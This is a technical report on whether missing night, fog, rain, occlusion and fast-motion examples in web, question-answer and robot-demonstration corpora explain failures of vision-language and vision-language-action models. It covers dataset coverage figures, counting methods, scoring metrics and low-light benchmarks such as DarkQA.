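# Missing night, fog, rain, occlusion and fast motion in vision-language training data

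## The models, the data they learn from and the claim about missing conditions

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, or scores how well an image and a text match. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. Both learn from corpora, which are large collections of training data such as captioned pictures, questions and answers about scenes, and recordings of robots or cars at work. When trained models fail at night, in fog or rain, or when objects hide one another or move fast, a common explanation is that the corpora contain too few examples of those conditions. This explanation combines several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

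### From captions to motor commands

*Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes contrastive learning, one way to train a VLM. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training moves the lists closer together for a matching image and text, and further apart for a mismatched pair. CLIP, a widely used model of this type, can score how well "a red door" fits a photograph, but it cannot write a sentence. Models such as LLaVA add a language model that writes. Their developers then train them on instructions paired with the desired responses, called instruction tuning, so that they answer questions about a picture.

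The term "vision-language-action model" (VLA) dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind system. RT-2 represents robot actions as text tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, so the model can output actions the same way it outputs words. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the general form as a policy π(A | o), which gives the probability of actions A for an observation o. The observation consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The output is usually a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries them out, takes new images and runs the model again. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs use only the current moment as input, so an object hidden behind a van for two seconds is missing from the model's input during that time.

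*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines VLAs more narrowly and excludes systems in which a VLM only picks from a list of ready-made skills. Such systems still act on the VLM's interpretation of the image, so a misinterpretation can lead them to the wrong skill.

### Three layers of data

The largest layer of training data consists of image-text pairs from the web, from which models learn what the things that words name look like. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models in Robotics* that web repositories contain no robot actions, no sensor streams that change over time and no interaction with the physical world. What models learn about darkness or rain from this layer depends on when people take photographs and how they caption them. For example, a picture of a dark street captioned "our last evening in Lisbon"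 shows night, but the caption doesn't name anything in the street.

Each example in question-answer data about scenes has a picture, a question such as "What colour is the traffic light?" or "How many people are waiting to cross?", and the correct answer. These data train a model to pick out particular things, but they can also train an answer habit, which is a tendency to give the usual answer to a kind of question whatever the image shows. If the answer to "Is the road ahead clear?" is nearly always "yes", a model can do well in training with little use of the picture. Developers often keep captions and question-answer data in the mixture while they train a model on robot actions, so that it keeps its general knowledge. NaVid, a model that steers a robot using video from a single camera, learned from 510,000 navigation samples and 763,000 web samples.

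Demonstrations are the layer that contains behaviour. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes each one as containing camera images, a sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. Usually a person produced the actions by steering the robot remotely. For cars, logs of human driving serve as demonstrations. Datasets in this layer are much smaller. RT-1, a forerunner of RT-2, learned from about 130,000 task attempts by 13 robots of one type, and π0, a more recent VLA, learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings.

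*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges such sources as a pyramid, with web data at the base, real-robot recordings at the top, and simulation, video of people at work and demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers in between. Towards the top, the data are closer to what a robot must do but harder to expand, because "every hour needs hardware, an operator, and a reset". This makes rare conditions difficult to cover. The web could easily supply foggy nights but contains no actions, and people recording demonstrations can seldom wait for fog.

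One layer also does not simply replace another. The developers of π0.5, a VLA for household robots, retrained it without some of its data sources. Kadam and Parsa summarise the outcome: data from other robots and environments mattered in unfamiliar homes, whereas web data mainly helped with objects that the robot data lacked. Web pictures of fog may therefore help a robot name objects in fog without teaching it how to drive there.

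### A red door at noon and on a foggy night

*Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) reports tests in which a mobile robot has to drive to an object named in words. Suppose a delivery robot receives a similar instruction, "stop at the red door". At noon, the door is a patch of bright red pixels from thirty metres away. The robot matches the words to the patch, drives towards it and stops.

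On a foggy night, the same door looks dull brown under a street lamp and becomes visible only at six metres. A gap in the web pairs could matter because the model has linked "red" to bright red and hardly ever to lamp-lit brown. A gap in the question-answer data could matter because, if every door in those data was easy to see, the model has had no practice with pictures where the right answer is "I cannot tell". Even if the model recognises the door, the robot has had no demonstration of what to do when one appears at six metres, because in every demonstration the operator saw the door from far off and began to brake at fifteen.

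Alternatively, the problem may lie in the image rather than the training corpora. In thick enough fog, too little light from the door reaches the camera to leave a trace in the image, and no training on such images would help.

### Conditions, coverage and distribution shift

A condition here means a state of the scene or camera that changes how things look without changing what they are. This report covers night, fog, rain, occlusion (one object hiding another) and fast motion. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. It calls a change to a task visual if the change alters the distribution of images at the start, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. It classes changes in lighting, image blur and partial occlusion as purely visual. The red door example suggests that visual and behavioural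 changes are harder to separate outdoors, since a careful operator would drive more slowly in fog.

Coverage is how much of a corpus shows a given condition, and a coverage gap is a condition that is common in use but rare or absent in the training corpus. Coverage can be counted for the condition alone or for the condition together with the objects, tasks and descriptions that matter, and the two counts can differ enormously. For example, if 5% of pictures showed night, 1% showed fog and one in 10,000 showed a red door, all independently, then one picture in 20 million would show a red door on a foggy night. A web corpus of a billion image-text pairs would hold about fifty such pictures, and a robot corpus the size of RT-1's would almost certainly hold none.

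Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ in make-up from the data it was trained on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests for such shifts, treats the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training distribution is the sum of q_d · P_d over all domains, where q_d is that domain's share. These shares change when the model is put to use. If night has a share of zero in training, the model must generalise to a domain absent from its training data. With a small share, training may do little to correct the model's errors on night images, because they barely affect the average error. The paper adds that many real cases fall between these two.

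The simplest form of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. A shift does not always hurt performance, so the effect of each condition has to be measured. While assembling their tests, Koh and colleagues found several real shifts that reduced model performance little or not at all, including one in object recognition for driving in new locations.

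### Coverage gap and information loss

Information loss means that the evidence never reaches the image, so no amount of training on such images can recover it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the related idea of "degraded environmental observability" in *ObsDriveBench*, a driving test set with camera, laser and radar data. They argue that the sensors become unreliable and disagree with one another in fog, rain, snow and low light.

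The distinction between a coverage gap and information loss follows an older one between two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the second in a dictionary. The paper also shows that which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what is measured. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available. For the robot, radar or a heat camera could provide that second feature. However, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring more features per example can increase the uncertainty that stems from too few examples. A robot with a new sensor therefore needs training data from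 that sensor, including data recorded in fog.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data do not always close a coverage gap. The proof uses two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All training examples come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. In region 1, the label equals J. A model's uncertainty about a label in region 1 therefore stays at one bit however many examples from region 0 it trains on, while a single example from region 1 removes all of that uncertainty. If region 0 stands for clear days and region 1 for foggy nights, more clear-day pictures would not reduce the model's uncertainty about foggy nights.

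Young also treats the case in which a share η of the training examples comes from region 1. Random sampling then achieves almost nothing until the number of examples is on the order of 1/η. For the red door, which has one picture in 20 million, that means tens of millions of pictures. This construction is a worst case. Real doors keep their shape and handles after dark, so a model can learn something about night from daytime pictures, but how much it learns has to be measured.

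The two problems usually occur together. Fog makes an image unfamiliar and also removes detail from it, so it is impossible to tell from a lower score how much of the loss each problem caused.

### How researchers score the models

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and it should be compared with the result of random guessing. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy on average, so a model that falls from 70% to 40% loses two thirds of its lead over guessing.

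Average precision is a measure of accuracy for detectors, which draw boxes around objects. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the object's true box enough. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Including boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. Han and colleagues define average precision as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r, AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1. A detector that misses distant cars in fog can have the same average precision as one that reports cars where there are none.

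Success rate is the share of trials in which a robot completes its task. Gao and colleagues score each trial as 0 or 1, while some studies give partial credit for steps. Robot trials are slow and samples are often small. With ten trials, one lucky success raises the rate by ten percentage points. Navigation studies often add a version that penalises detours by multiplying each success by l / max(p, l), where l is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the path the robot took.

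Trajectory error measures distance from a reference path. For a robot that estimates its own position, it is the square root of the mean squared distance between estimated and true positions. For driving models that plan a route, researchers commonly use the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver followed, which measures imitation more than safety. Collision rate is the share of runs or planned paths in which the vehicle hits something. It means little without the success rate, because a robot that never moves has a collision rate of zero.

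Degradation is how much any of these scores falls (or, for the two error measures, rises) from clear conditions to a given condition. Studies may report a drop from 80% to 60% as 20 percentage points or as a quarter of the original score. Many studies test on synthetic corruption, meaning darkness, fog, rain or blur that software adds to a clear image. A model that is robust to such images may not be robust to real weather.

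### The claim in four premises

*DriveDiTFit* (Tu et al., 2024) states that driving datasets consist mostly of clear weather and daylight, which often leads to worse performance at night and in bad weather. Extended to robots in general, this claim has four premises.

1. The corpora contain little of these conditions. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a survey of 2021, asserted this of common driving datasets. "How much night, fog, rain, occlusion and motion the data contain" checks it for all three layers.
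2. Models do worse in these conditions. The sections on night, on fog, rain and snow, on hidden objects and on fast motion give the measurements, and "When test scores mislead" asks how far to trust them.
3. The scarcity in premise 1 causes the degradation in premise 2. This is the subject of "Whether missing data cause the failures", and "Ways to reduce the failures" bears on it too, since adding the missing data is itself a test.
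4. The loss carries through to robot tasks. The four sections on the conditions take this up wherever researchers have tested whole robots or vehicles.

Premises 1 and 2 could both hold while premise 3 fails. Night pictures are both scarce and dark, and the darkness alone might explain the lower scores. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to change the training data while keeping the test images fixed. Comparing day scores with night scores cannot separate them, however large the difference.

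Premise 4 does not follow from the others. A robot that misjudges the door at six metres can move closer and look again, which a model answering a question about a single photograph cannot do. The robot can also brake late, overshoot and end up facing a wall that appears in none of its demonstrations, where its next action is likely to be worse than the last.

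## How much night, fog, rain, occlusion and motion the data contain

Premise 1, that the corpora contain little of these conditions, holds only for some conditions and some corpora. Common driving datasets contain almost no fog, but several include many night scenes, and in one of the largest about half of the labelled objects are partly hidden. The most detailed survey of web images measures light levels but not weather. For robot demonstrations, the premise rests mainly on reasoning about how people record them.

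### Share, joint coverage and coverage in words

The simplest measure is the share of images that show a condition. A low share is a coverage gap only if the condition is common where the model is used. If a delivery robot spends one hour in 200 in fog, a corpus with 0.5% foggy images matches that proportion, but it may still have too few of them to learn from.

Joint coverage is the share of images that show a condition together with a particular object or task. If 0.5% of the images in a corpus of 1,000,000 show fog and 1% show cyclists, the corpus has 5,000 foggy images and 10,000 images with cyclists. If fog and cyclists occur independently, the expected number of images that show both is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 50. A developer who keeps a fifth of the corpus for testing can expect to have 40 of these left for training.

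In real data, how often a condition appears can depend on the object. *FOCUS* (2021) is a set of about 21,000 images of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings. Across its ten kinds of object, about 5% of the images show night, 2.7% fog and 0.9% rain. One kind of object appears in 180 night images, or 17% of them, but in only one foggy image and three rainy ones. If it made up the same share of the foggy images, there would be about 100 foggy images of it.

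Two conditions can also be nearly independent. *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) describes a dataset in which about 51% of the images show fog and 17% show city light shows or lit passenger ships. Both appear in 8.5% of the images, close to the 8.7% expected if they were independent.

Researchers often use synthetic images for rare combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* (2025) presents 11,200 image pairs made by adding rain to dry night scenes from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. It has 512 real photographs. In *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), the "Night Rainy" and "Dusk Rainy" test sets are also synthetic versions of BDD100K images. Readers who rely on the names of such sets will overestimate how much real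 night-rain data researchers have.

Coverage in words is the share of training texts that mention a condition, or whose correct answer depends on it. For a picture of a cyclist in fog, the caption "cyclist in thick fog" helps the model connect the word with how fog looks. A question such as "Is the cyclist clear enough to overtake safely?" goes further, because the model must take the fog into account to answer it.

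Web text is a poor source of links between images and words for conditions such as night or fog. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that web corpora take their text from alt-text, the description a web page stores for an image, or from nearby text. The developers of Conceptual Captions, a corpus of 3.3 million pairs, cleaned the alt-text heavily and replaced specific terms with more general ones. The original texts often contained dates and places, some of which would have hinted at the season or the hour.

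Datasets can also contain a lot of bad weather but no sentences describing it. Princeton's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* include Seeing Through Fog, with 12,000 samples from over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and 1,500 from a fog chamber. Its labels are boxes around objects and tags for weather, time of day and road condition. K-Radar, another adverse-weather sensor dataset, was also made without language annotations, and Yan and colleagues added them for ObsDriveBench. A program can turn these labels into a sentence such as "a foggy road with two cars", but the model still has no questions whose answers depend on the fog.

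### How researchers count conditions

The quickest method is to rely on what dataset developers report. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) compared 265 datasets and scored the perception datasets on their variety of weather, times of day, scene types and places. Where developers claimed diverse conditions without giving details, the survey used the median value. A dataset with an unsupported claim of diversity could therefore score higher than one whose developers honestly reported little variety. The method helps in choosing among many datasets, but it doesn't measure how much fog any of them contains.

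Instruments are more reliable. *AIR-VIEW* (2025) pairs pictures from fixed aviation weather cameras with visibility readings, in miles, from sensors at the same sites, so researchers can set the threshold for fog after the data are collected. Pictures scraped from the web don't have these readings.

Many cameras do store their settings in the image file. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, used the aperture number N, the exposure time t in seconds and the sensor's sensitivity (ISO). Together these give an exposure value:

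EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

On automatic settings, a camera's exposure value is high in bright light and low in dim light. An aperture of f/4, an exposure of 1/125 second and ISO 100 give a value of about 11, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos used as correct for their camera at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. An aperture of f/2.8, an exposure of 1/15 second and ISO 400 give about 5, their value for 10 lux, or twilight. Exposure values can't be used to distinguish a dim room from a street at dusk, and they are misleading when photographers override the automatic settings. They also can't be used to detect fog, since a foggy noon and a cloudy noon can have the same value.

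Human labels cover weather directly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, collected tags for six kinds of weather and three times of day. The main weakness of such labels is that many schemes allow only one per image. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, divided 38,054 samples from the driving dataset nuScenes into 25,105 day, 3,983 night and 8,966 rain samples. These figures add up to the total, so each sample is in only one group. Any rainy nights are counted as either night or rain, and the split doesn't show how many there are.

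Labellers also need a way to express doubt. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) accepted a label when at least two of three people agreed and otherwise recorded "Unknown". The labelling prompt in *WorldUAV* (2026), a project that synthesises drone data, requires exactly one of sunny, cloudy, foggy, rainy and snowy, even when the weather is uncertain. It counts wet roads and umbrellas as signs of rain, so a street an hour after a shower can be labelled rainy. Time of day is labelled separately, so the labels can record a foggy night but not fog and rain together.

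Only automatic classifiers are affordable for tagging millions of images. Yu and colleagues' 2018 classifier got about 50–60% of weather and scene tags right. Ouattara and colleagues report much better results, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) above 96% on their own test images and above 78% on datasets from elsewhere. The lower figure better indicates how such a classifier would perform on a new corpus.

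Even a good classifier can badly overcount a rare condition. Let p be the true share of foggy images, s the share of foggy images that the classifier recognises, and f the share of other images that it wrongly calls foggy. The share it reports is then

s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of foggy images (s) and wrongly labels 2% of fog-free images as foggy (f). On a test set that is half foggy, 98% of the images it labels foggy are correct. In the corpus of 1,000,000 images with 0.5% fog, it finds 4,500 of the 5,000 foggy images but adds 19,900 false positives. The estimated share of fog is then 2.4%, almost five times the true share, and only 18% of the images labeled foggy are correct. A researcher who knows s and f can solve for the true share, p, but the result is sensitive to small errors in f. If the researcher believes f is 1% when it is really 2%, the corrected share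 is 1.6% instead of 0.5%.

Some researchers infer what a corpus contains from a model's failures. In *In Rain or Shine*, Marathe, Walambe and Kotecha (2022) trained a detector on PASCAL VOC, a general image dataset, and tested it on 1,000 traffic pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. Mean average precision fell from 74.95 to 3.75, and they concluded that the training set has a "good-weather" bias. They may be right, but the fall could have other causes, because the traffic pictures differ from VOC's in more than weather and the weather also removes information from them.

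### Web images

Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 13 datasets containing 1.3 billion images, including LAION-400M and COYO, two large web corpora of image-text pairs. They could download 980 million of the images, and 44.7 million (3.3% of the total) still had all three camera settings. Of the photographs with metadata, 72% were taken with automatic exposure. The exposure values indicate that most of the images come from well-lit places, indoors or outdoors, which supports premise 1 with respect to light.

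The evidence is weakest for the largest datasets. Only 1.4% of images in LAION-400M and 2.1% in COYO had the three settings, compared with 62% in a dataset drawn from Flickr and 46% in one drawn from Wikipedia. The Flickr and Wikipedia datasets make up about 3% of the images surveyed but nearly half of those with settings. Images that keep their metadata may also differ from the rest, for example if shops and news sites remove it more often than amateur photographers do. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more variety of exposure in LAION than in the other datasets, so the older, smaller datasets are a poor guide to LAION.

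The age of the images also limits coverage. Most pictures in ImageNet and COCO, two widely used training datasets, are more than ten years old. Their night scenes come from older cameras and have more noise than a current phone would produce.

Exposure values don't indicate weather, so the survey doesn't show how much fog or rain LAION contains. LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. If even 0.1% of them showed fog, that would be 5.85 million images, though their captions might not mention the fog.

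For *Weather Classification*, Villarreal Guerra, Khanam and colleagues (2018) searched Flickr, Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons for 1,100 freely licensed pictures each of fog, rain and snow. They found fog relatively easily but had trouble finding rain, which is an indirect clue to how common each is on those sites. In driving data, rain is more common than fog, which is one reason to check premise 1 separately for each layer of data.

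### Driving data

Mirza and colleagues report that KITTI, a popular driving benchmark, contains no night, rain, fog or snow, and that nuScenes and the Waymo dataset contain night and rain but no fog or snow. Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *WeatherProof* that Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets, also avoids adverse weather. Foggy Cityscapes uses the same clear images with fog added by software.

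"Adverse conditions" is too broad a category, because a dataset such as BDD100K can contain many night images and almost no foggy ones. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded its videos from journeys in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Yu and colleagues describe day and night videos as about equal in number. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (Wang, Shen and Lauer, 2024) counts 3,929 night images among the 10,000 in the validation set. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) gives 725 rainy images for the same set and only 13 foggy ones, too few even to test a model on. Night images outnumber foggy ones by about 300 to one. If the rest of BDD100K has the same proportion of fog, about 130 of its 100,000 labelled frames are foggy.

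Later users of BDD100K found the same imbalance. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) notes the shortage of fog scenes in the dataset. BDD100K had enough night scenes for *SUSTechGAN* (2024), a system that generates driving images, but too few rain scenes, so the developers added more from YouTube.

Specialised datasets fill some of these gaps on a small scale. ACDC has about 1,000 images each of fog, night, rain and snow. Other datasets cover boats instead of road traffic. In the inland-waterway dataset, fog without city or ship lights makes up 42% of the images and rain only 4%. *MariData* (Henriksson, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) presents 7,000 sea images, of which 16% show fog and 10% show night.

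| Corpus | Size | Documented coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 413.6 million pairs | Camera settings for 1.4% of images; weather not measured | Kotseruba and Tsotsos |
| COYO | 747 million pairs | Camera settings for 2.1% of images; weather not measured | Kotseruba and Tsotsos |
| FOCUS | about 21,000 images | 5% night, 2.7% fog, 0.9% rain | *FOCUS* |
| KITTI | 7,481 images | No night, rain, fog or snow | Mirza and colleagues |
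| Cityscapes | 25,000 images | No adverse weather | Gella and colleagues |
| nuScenes | 38,054 samples | 10% night, 24% rain; no fog or snow | Mirza and colleagues |
| Waymo | 1,150 sequences | Some night and rain; no fog or snow | Mirza and colleagues; size from Yu and colleagues |
| BDD100K, validation set | 10,000 images | 39% night, 7% rain, 0.13% fog | Wang and colleagues; *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* |
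| BDD100K, tracking set | 3.3 million boxes | Two thirds of boxes marked as occluded | Yu and colleagues |
| ACDC | 4,006 images | About a quarter each of fog, night, rain and snow | *SUSTechGAN* |
| Inland-waterway dataset | about 32,500 images | 51% fog (with or without lights), 4% rain | *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* |
| MariData | 7,000 images | 16% fog, 10% night | Henriksson and colleagues |

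Occlusion is common in driving data. About half of the labelled objects in BDD100K's still images are partly hidden. In the dataset's object-tracking videos, Yu and colleagues mark 2.2 million of 3.3 million boxes as occluded. Nearly four in five bicycle boxes are marked this way (26,000 of 33,000), so the dataset has many examples of occluded bicycles. However, the labels don't record how much of an object is hidden. A car with a hidden bumper counts the same as a pedestrian with only their head visible, so severe occlusion may still be rare.

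Motion is harder to count because a single picture does not record speed. Exposure times give a hint, and in *SNAP*'s survey they cluster at 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 of a second. A cyclist crossing the view at 6 metres per second moves 10 centimetres in 1/60 of a second, which is enough to blur the outline at close range but is hardly noticeable far away. The metadata do not include an object's speed or distance, so the share of blurred objects remains unknown. BDD100K's videos come with position and motion readings from which a researcher could calculate the recording car's speed, but not the speed of other road users. A model can also learn little about motion from videos that contain fast objects, as "Fast motion" discusses.

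Claims about how often datasets show particular road users in particular conditions are mostly asserted without counts. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gives pedestrians crossing in low light as an example of an event that datasets rarely capture. This is plausible for datasets with few night images. BDD100K has thousands, so checking the claim there would require counting the pedestrians in them.

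### Robot demonstrations

Descriptions of robot datasets, such as those for RT-1 and π0, usually give the size in attempts or hours. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many of the recordings show dim light, hidden objects or fast motion.

The way people record robot demonstrations gives some reason to expect gaps. An operator steering a robot remotely has to see what it is doing, which favours good lighting, and laboratories usually have steady lighting. Operators also have a reason to move slowly, because someone has to reset the scene if the robot drops a cup. A corpus of careful, slow movements would contain few examples of catching a rolling object, however long it was. Occlusion is probably more common, because the robot's own arm often passes between a fixed camera and the object. These are all inferences. Measuring light levels, speeds and how often objects are hidden in large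 collections such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID could confirm or refute them.

### Labels that do not match the content

A correct count of labels can still be a poor guide to what a model learns. When Villarreal Guerra and colleagues looked for pictures of rain, many of those tagged "rainy" showed drops on a window pane or things to do indoors on a rainy day. A model trained on such pairs would learn to associate "rainy" with wet glass and indoor activities, and would learn very little about how a street looks in a downpour. Keyword searches can also miss relevant pictures. To find enough pictures of fog, the team had to search with synonyms, other languages and the names of foggy towns.

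Henriksson and colleagues collected 703 correctly labelled night pictures of maritime scenes, but most show coasts and harbours under electric light. They trained an image generator to turn day scenes into night scenes, and it often added city lights and their reflections to open water. In the opposite direction, it turned a coast with dimly lit buildings into dense forest. The paper shows examples of these errors but doesn't count how often they occurred. The errors closely fit the training data, in which a tenth of the pictures were night scenes but hardly any showed a dark sea.

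### Why the gaps arise

Datasets contain little fog partly because fog is uncommon. *AIR-VIEW* uses fixed cameras, so no photographer chooses the moment, yet 80% of its samples have a visibility of nine miles or more. A corpus that samples the world evenly will therefore contain little fog unless its developers go where fog is common, as those of the inland-waterway dataset did.

The shortage of night images needs a different explanation, since night makes up about half of all hours. People mostly take photographs when they are awake and can see their subject, which would explain why web images come mainly from well-lit places. But people routinely drive after dark, so a dataset of ordinary journeys such as BDD100K includes night scenes without special effort to collect them.

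The choice of websites adds to this selection. *ALLaVA* (2024), an instruction-tuning dataset, includes 469,000 LAION images from 122,000 web domains. The most frequent domains include news sites, online shops, photo sellers and website builders. According to the paper, such commercial sites need attractive pictures, which guarantees good image quality. This could be a disadvantage for a model that has to work in the dark, since shops have little reason to publish dim or blurred photographs.

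Developers then filter what they have collected. For LAION-5B, they used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and dropped pairs with low scores. If CLIP recognises less in a dark picture, an accurate caption such as "bicycle by a wall" gets a lower score, and the filter is more likely to drop the pair. A model trained on the remaining pairs then has fewer examples of bicycles in the dark, and may inherit CLIP's weakness. A picture captioned "fog over the valley" might pass easily because the caption names the fog, while the filter could remove foggy pictures of other things whose captions don't mention it.

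Selecting images by aesthetics could have a similarly mixed effect. LAION Aesthetics consists of about 900 million pairs chosen because the images are pleasing. This filter may keep a misty sunrise or a city skyline at night but would probably exclude a badly lit car park.

Both effects on dark and hazy images are conjectures. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Models trained on datasets filtered by neural networks tended to have stronger social biases, even though the filtering improved performance on standard tests. Filtering can therefore change what a model learns in ways that standard test scores do not show, but the study did not examine lighting or weather.

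Cost matters most where people have to label the data by hand. Mirza and colleagues call it expensive to capture and annotate data in different weather. Conditions can also be left out because they are hard to work with. Henriksson and colleagues planned a category for storms at sea but removed it because the pictures ranged from calm grey water to violent whitecaps, which made training unstable.

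## Night and low light

Driving data covers night much better than fog, but a dark image contains less information than a bright one. In near-total darkness, some VLMs do no better than random guessing on questions about a room. One robot arm's success rate fell from 100% to zero when the light dropped to a third of its original level, while another arm did about as well at 45 lux as at 519. Much of the difference between the two arms comes from their cameras.

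### What darkness does to an image

A camera sensor counts the photons (particles of light) that reach each pixel during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so repeated counts of the same surface differ. If the average count is N, the typical variation is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal divided by its random variation, is therefore

SNR = N / √N = √N

If a pixel collects 1,000 photons at 200 lux, the light of an ordinary room, the count varies by about 32, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about 32. At 20 lux, the pixel collects 100 photons and the count varies by 10, so the ratio is 10. Reducing the light by a factor of 10 therefore reduces the ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

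The camera's electronics add read noise, which stays the same as the light dims. If this noise is equivalent to r photons, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). With r = 10, the same step from 200 to 20 lux lowers the ratio from 30 to 7, a factor of 4.3. In very dim light, the ratio falls almost in proportion to the light.

As light fades, small differences in brightness disappear first. If a door panel reflects 10% less light than its frame, a pixel on the panel might collect 900 photons at 200 lux and one on the frame 1,000. The difference of 100 is more than twice its random variation of about 44. At 20 lux, the difference is 10 and its variation about 14, so comparing two pixels often gives the wrong answer about which surface is brighter. Averaging over many neighbouring pixels reduces the noise, so a large door can remain recognisable when its keyhole is no longer visible.

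Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white. If the light from a surface is too weak to reach the first level above zero, the camera records pure black. This loss of information is called clipping. Software cannot recover the lost detail by multiplying the pixel values afterwards, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A higher gain, which amplifies the signal before storage, prevents some clipping but amplifies the noise as well.

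A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A camera that needs 10 milliseconds at 200 lux needs 100 milliseconds at 20 lux to collect the same amount of light. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 2 millimetres in the shorter time and 2 centimetres in the longer one, enough to smear a small cube across its own width. A camera that takes 30 images a second also cannot expose each for more than 33 milliseconds, so it would have to take fewer images per second to allow the longer exposure.

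### Night as a scene

Night is a kind of scene, and it doesn't always mean that little light reaches the camera. A petrol station at midnight can be brighter than a windowless storeroom at noon. Night streets also have headlights, glare, and reflections on wet asphalt. A headlight can turn its part of the image pure white while the pedestrian beside it clips to black, and no single exposure time suits both. Lamps also change how colours appear, as with the red door in the earlier example, even when plenty of light reaches the camera.

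The traffic also differs, with more taxis and fewer school buses at three in the morning. If a driving model scores lower on night images, the weak light, the glare and the different mix of road users could all contribute. The section "When test scores mislead" discusses this problem using the night subsets of driving datasets.

Darkening a daytime picture with software reproduces only some of these effects. *NightIQA* (Tian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real photographs in existing datasets for judging image quality are overwhelmingly from daytime, and that synthetic night images have flaws unlike those of real ones. After training on the paper's night data, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, judged the quality of night photographs more accurately than leading closed models. One would expect this if night data had been missing, but the training also taught the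 model the judging task itself, so the night images may not explain all of its advantage.

### Questions about dark rooms

An important advantage of synthetic darkness is that the room, the viewpoint and the question can all stay the same as the light changes. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a benchmark of about 9,400 questions on 3,911 views of 52 scanned homes. The questions cover the type of room, whether it suits an activity such as sleeping, whether it contains a given object, what colour an object is, and which object is closest. A program derived the answers from the scans' labels. The models had to choose from a short list of answers and could not reply that the picture was too dark.

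The benchmark has five darkness levels, at 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops below the original. Each stop halves the light, so the darkest level has 1/512 of the original light. To imitate a real camera, the software converts each picture back to estimated raw sensor values. It then adds photon noise, read noise, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors, and darkens the result. A second version of each picture is equally dark but has no added noise. In a comparison with real pairs of bright and dark photographs, the noise in the first version matched the camera's noise far better than simple darkening did.

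Ordinary image files store brightness as roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which keeps more values for dark tones. A white pixel of 255 therefore drops to 255 × 2^(−2/2.2), or about 136, at the first level of darkness and to about 15 at the fifth. The darkest noise-free pictures use only the lowest 16 of the 256 values.

Park and colleagues tested six open VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All of them became less accurate as the pictures got darker, though GPT-4o stayed ahead. At the two darkest levels, some models scored only about 30–35%, close to the 33.35% expected from random guessing (the number of answer options varies). At the darkest level, some did worse than GPT-4 did without any picture. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

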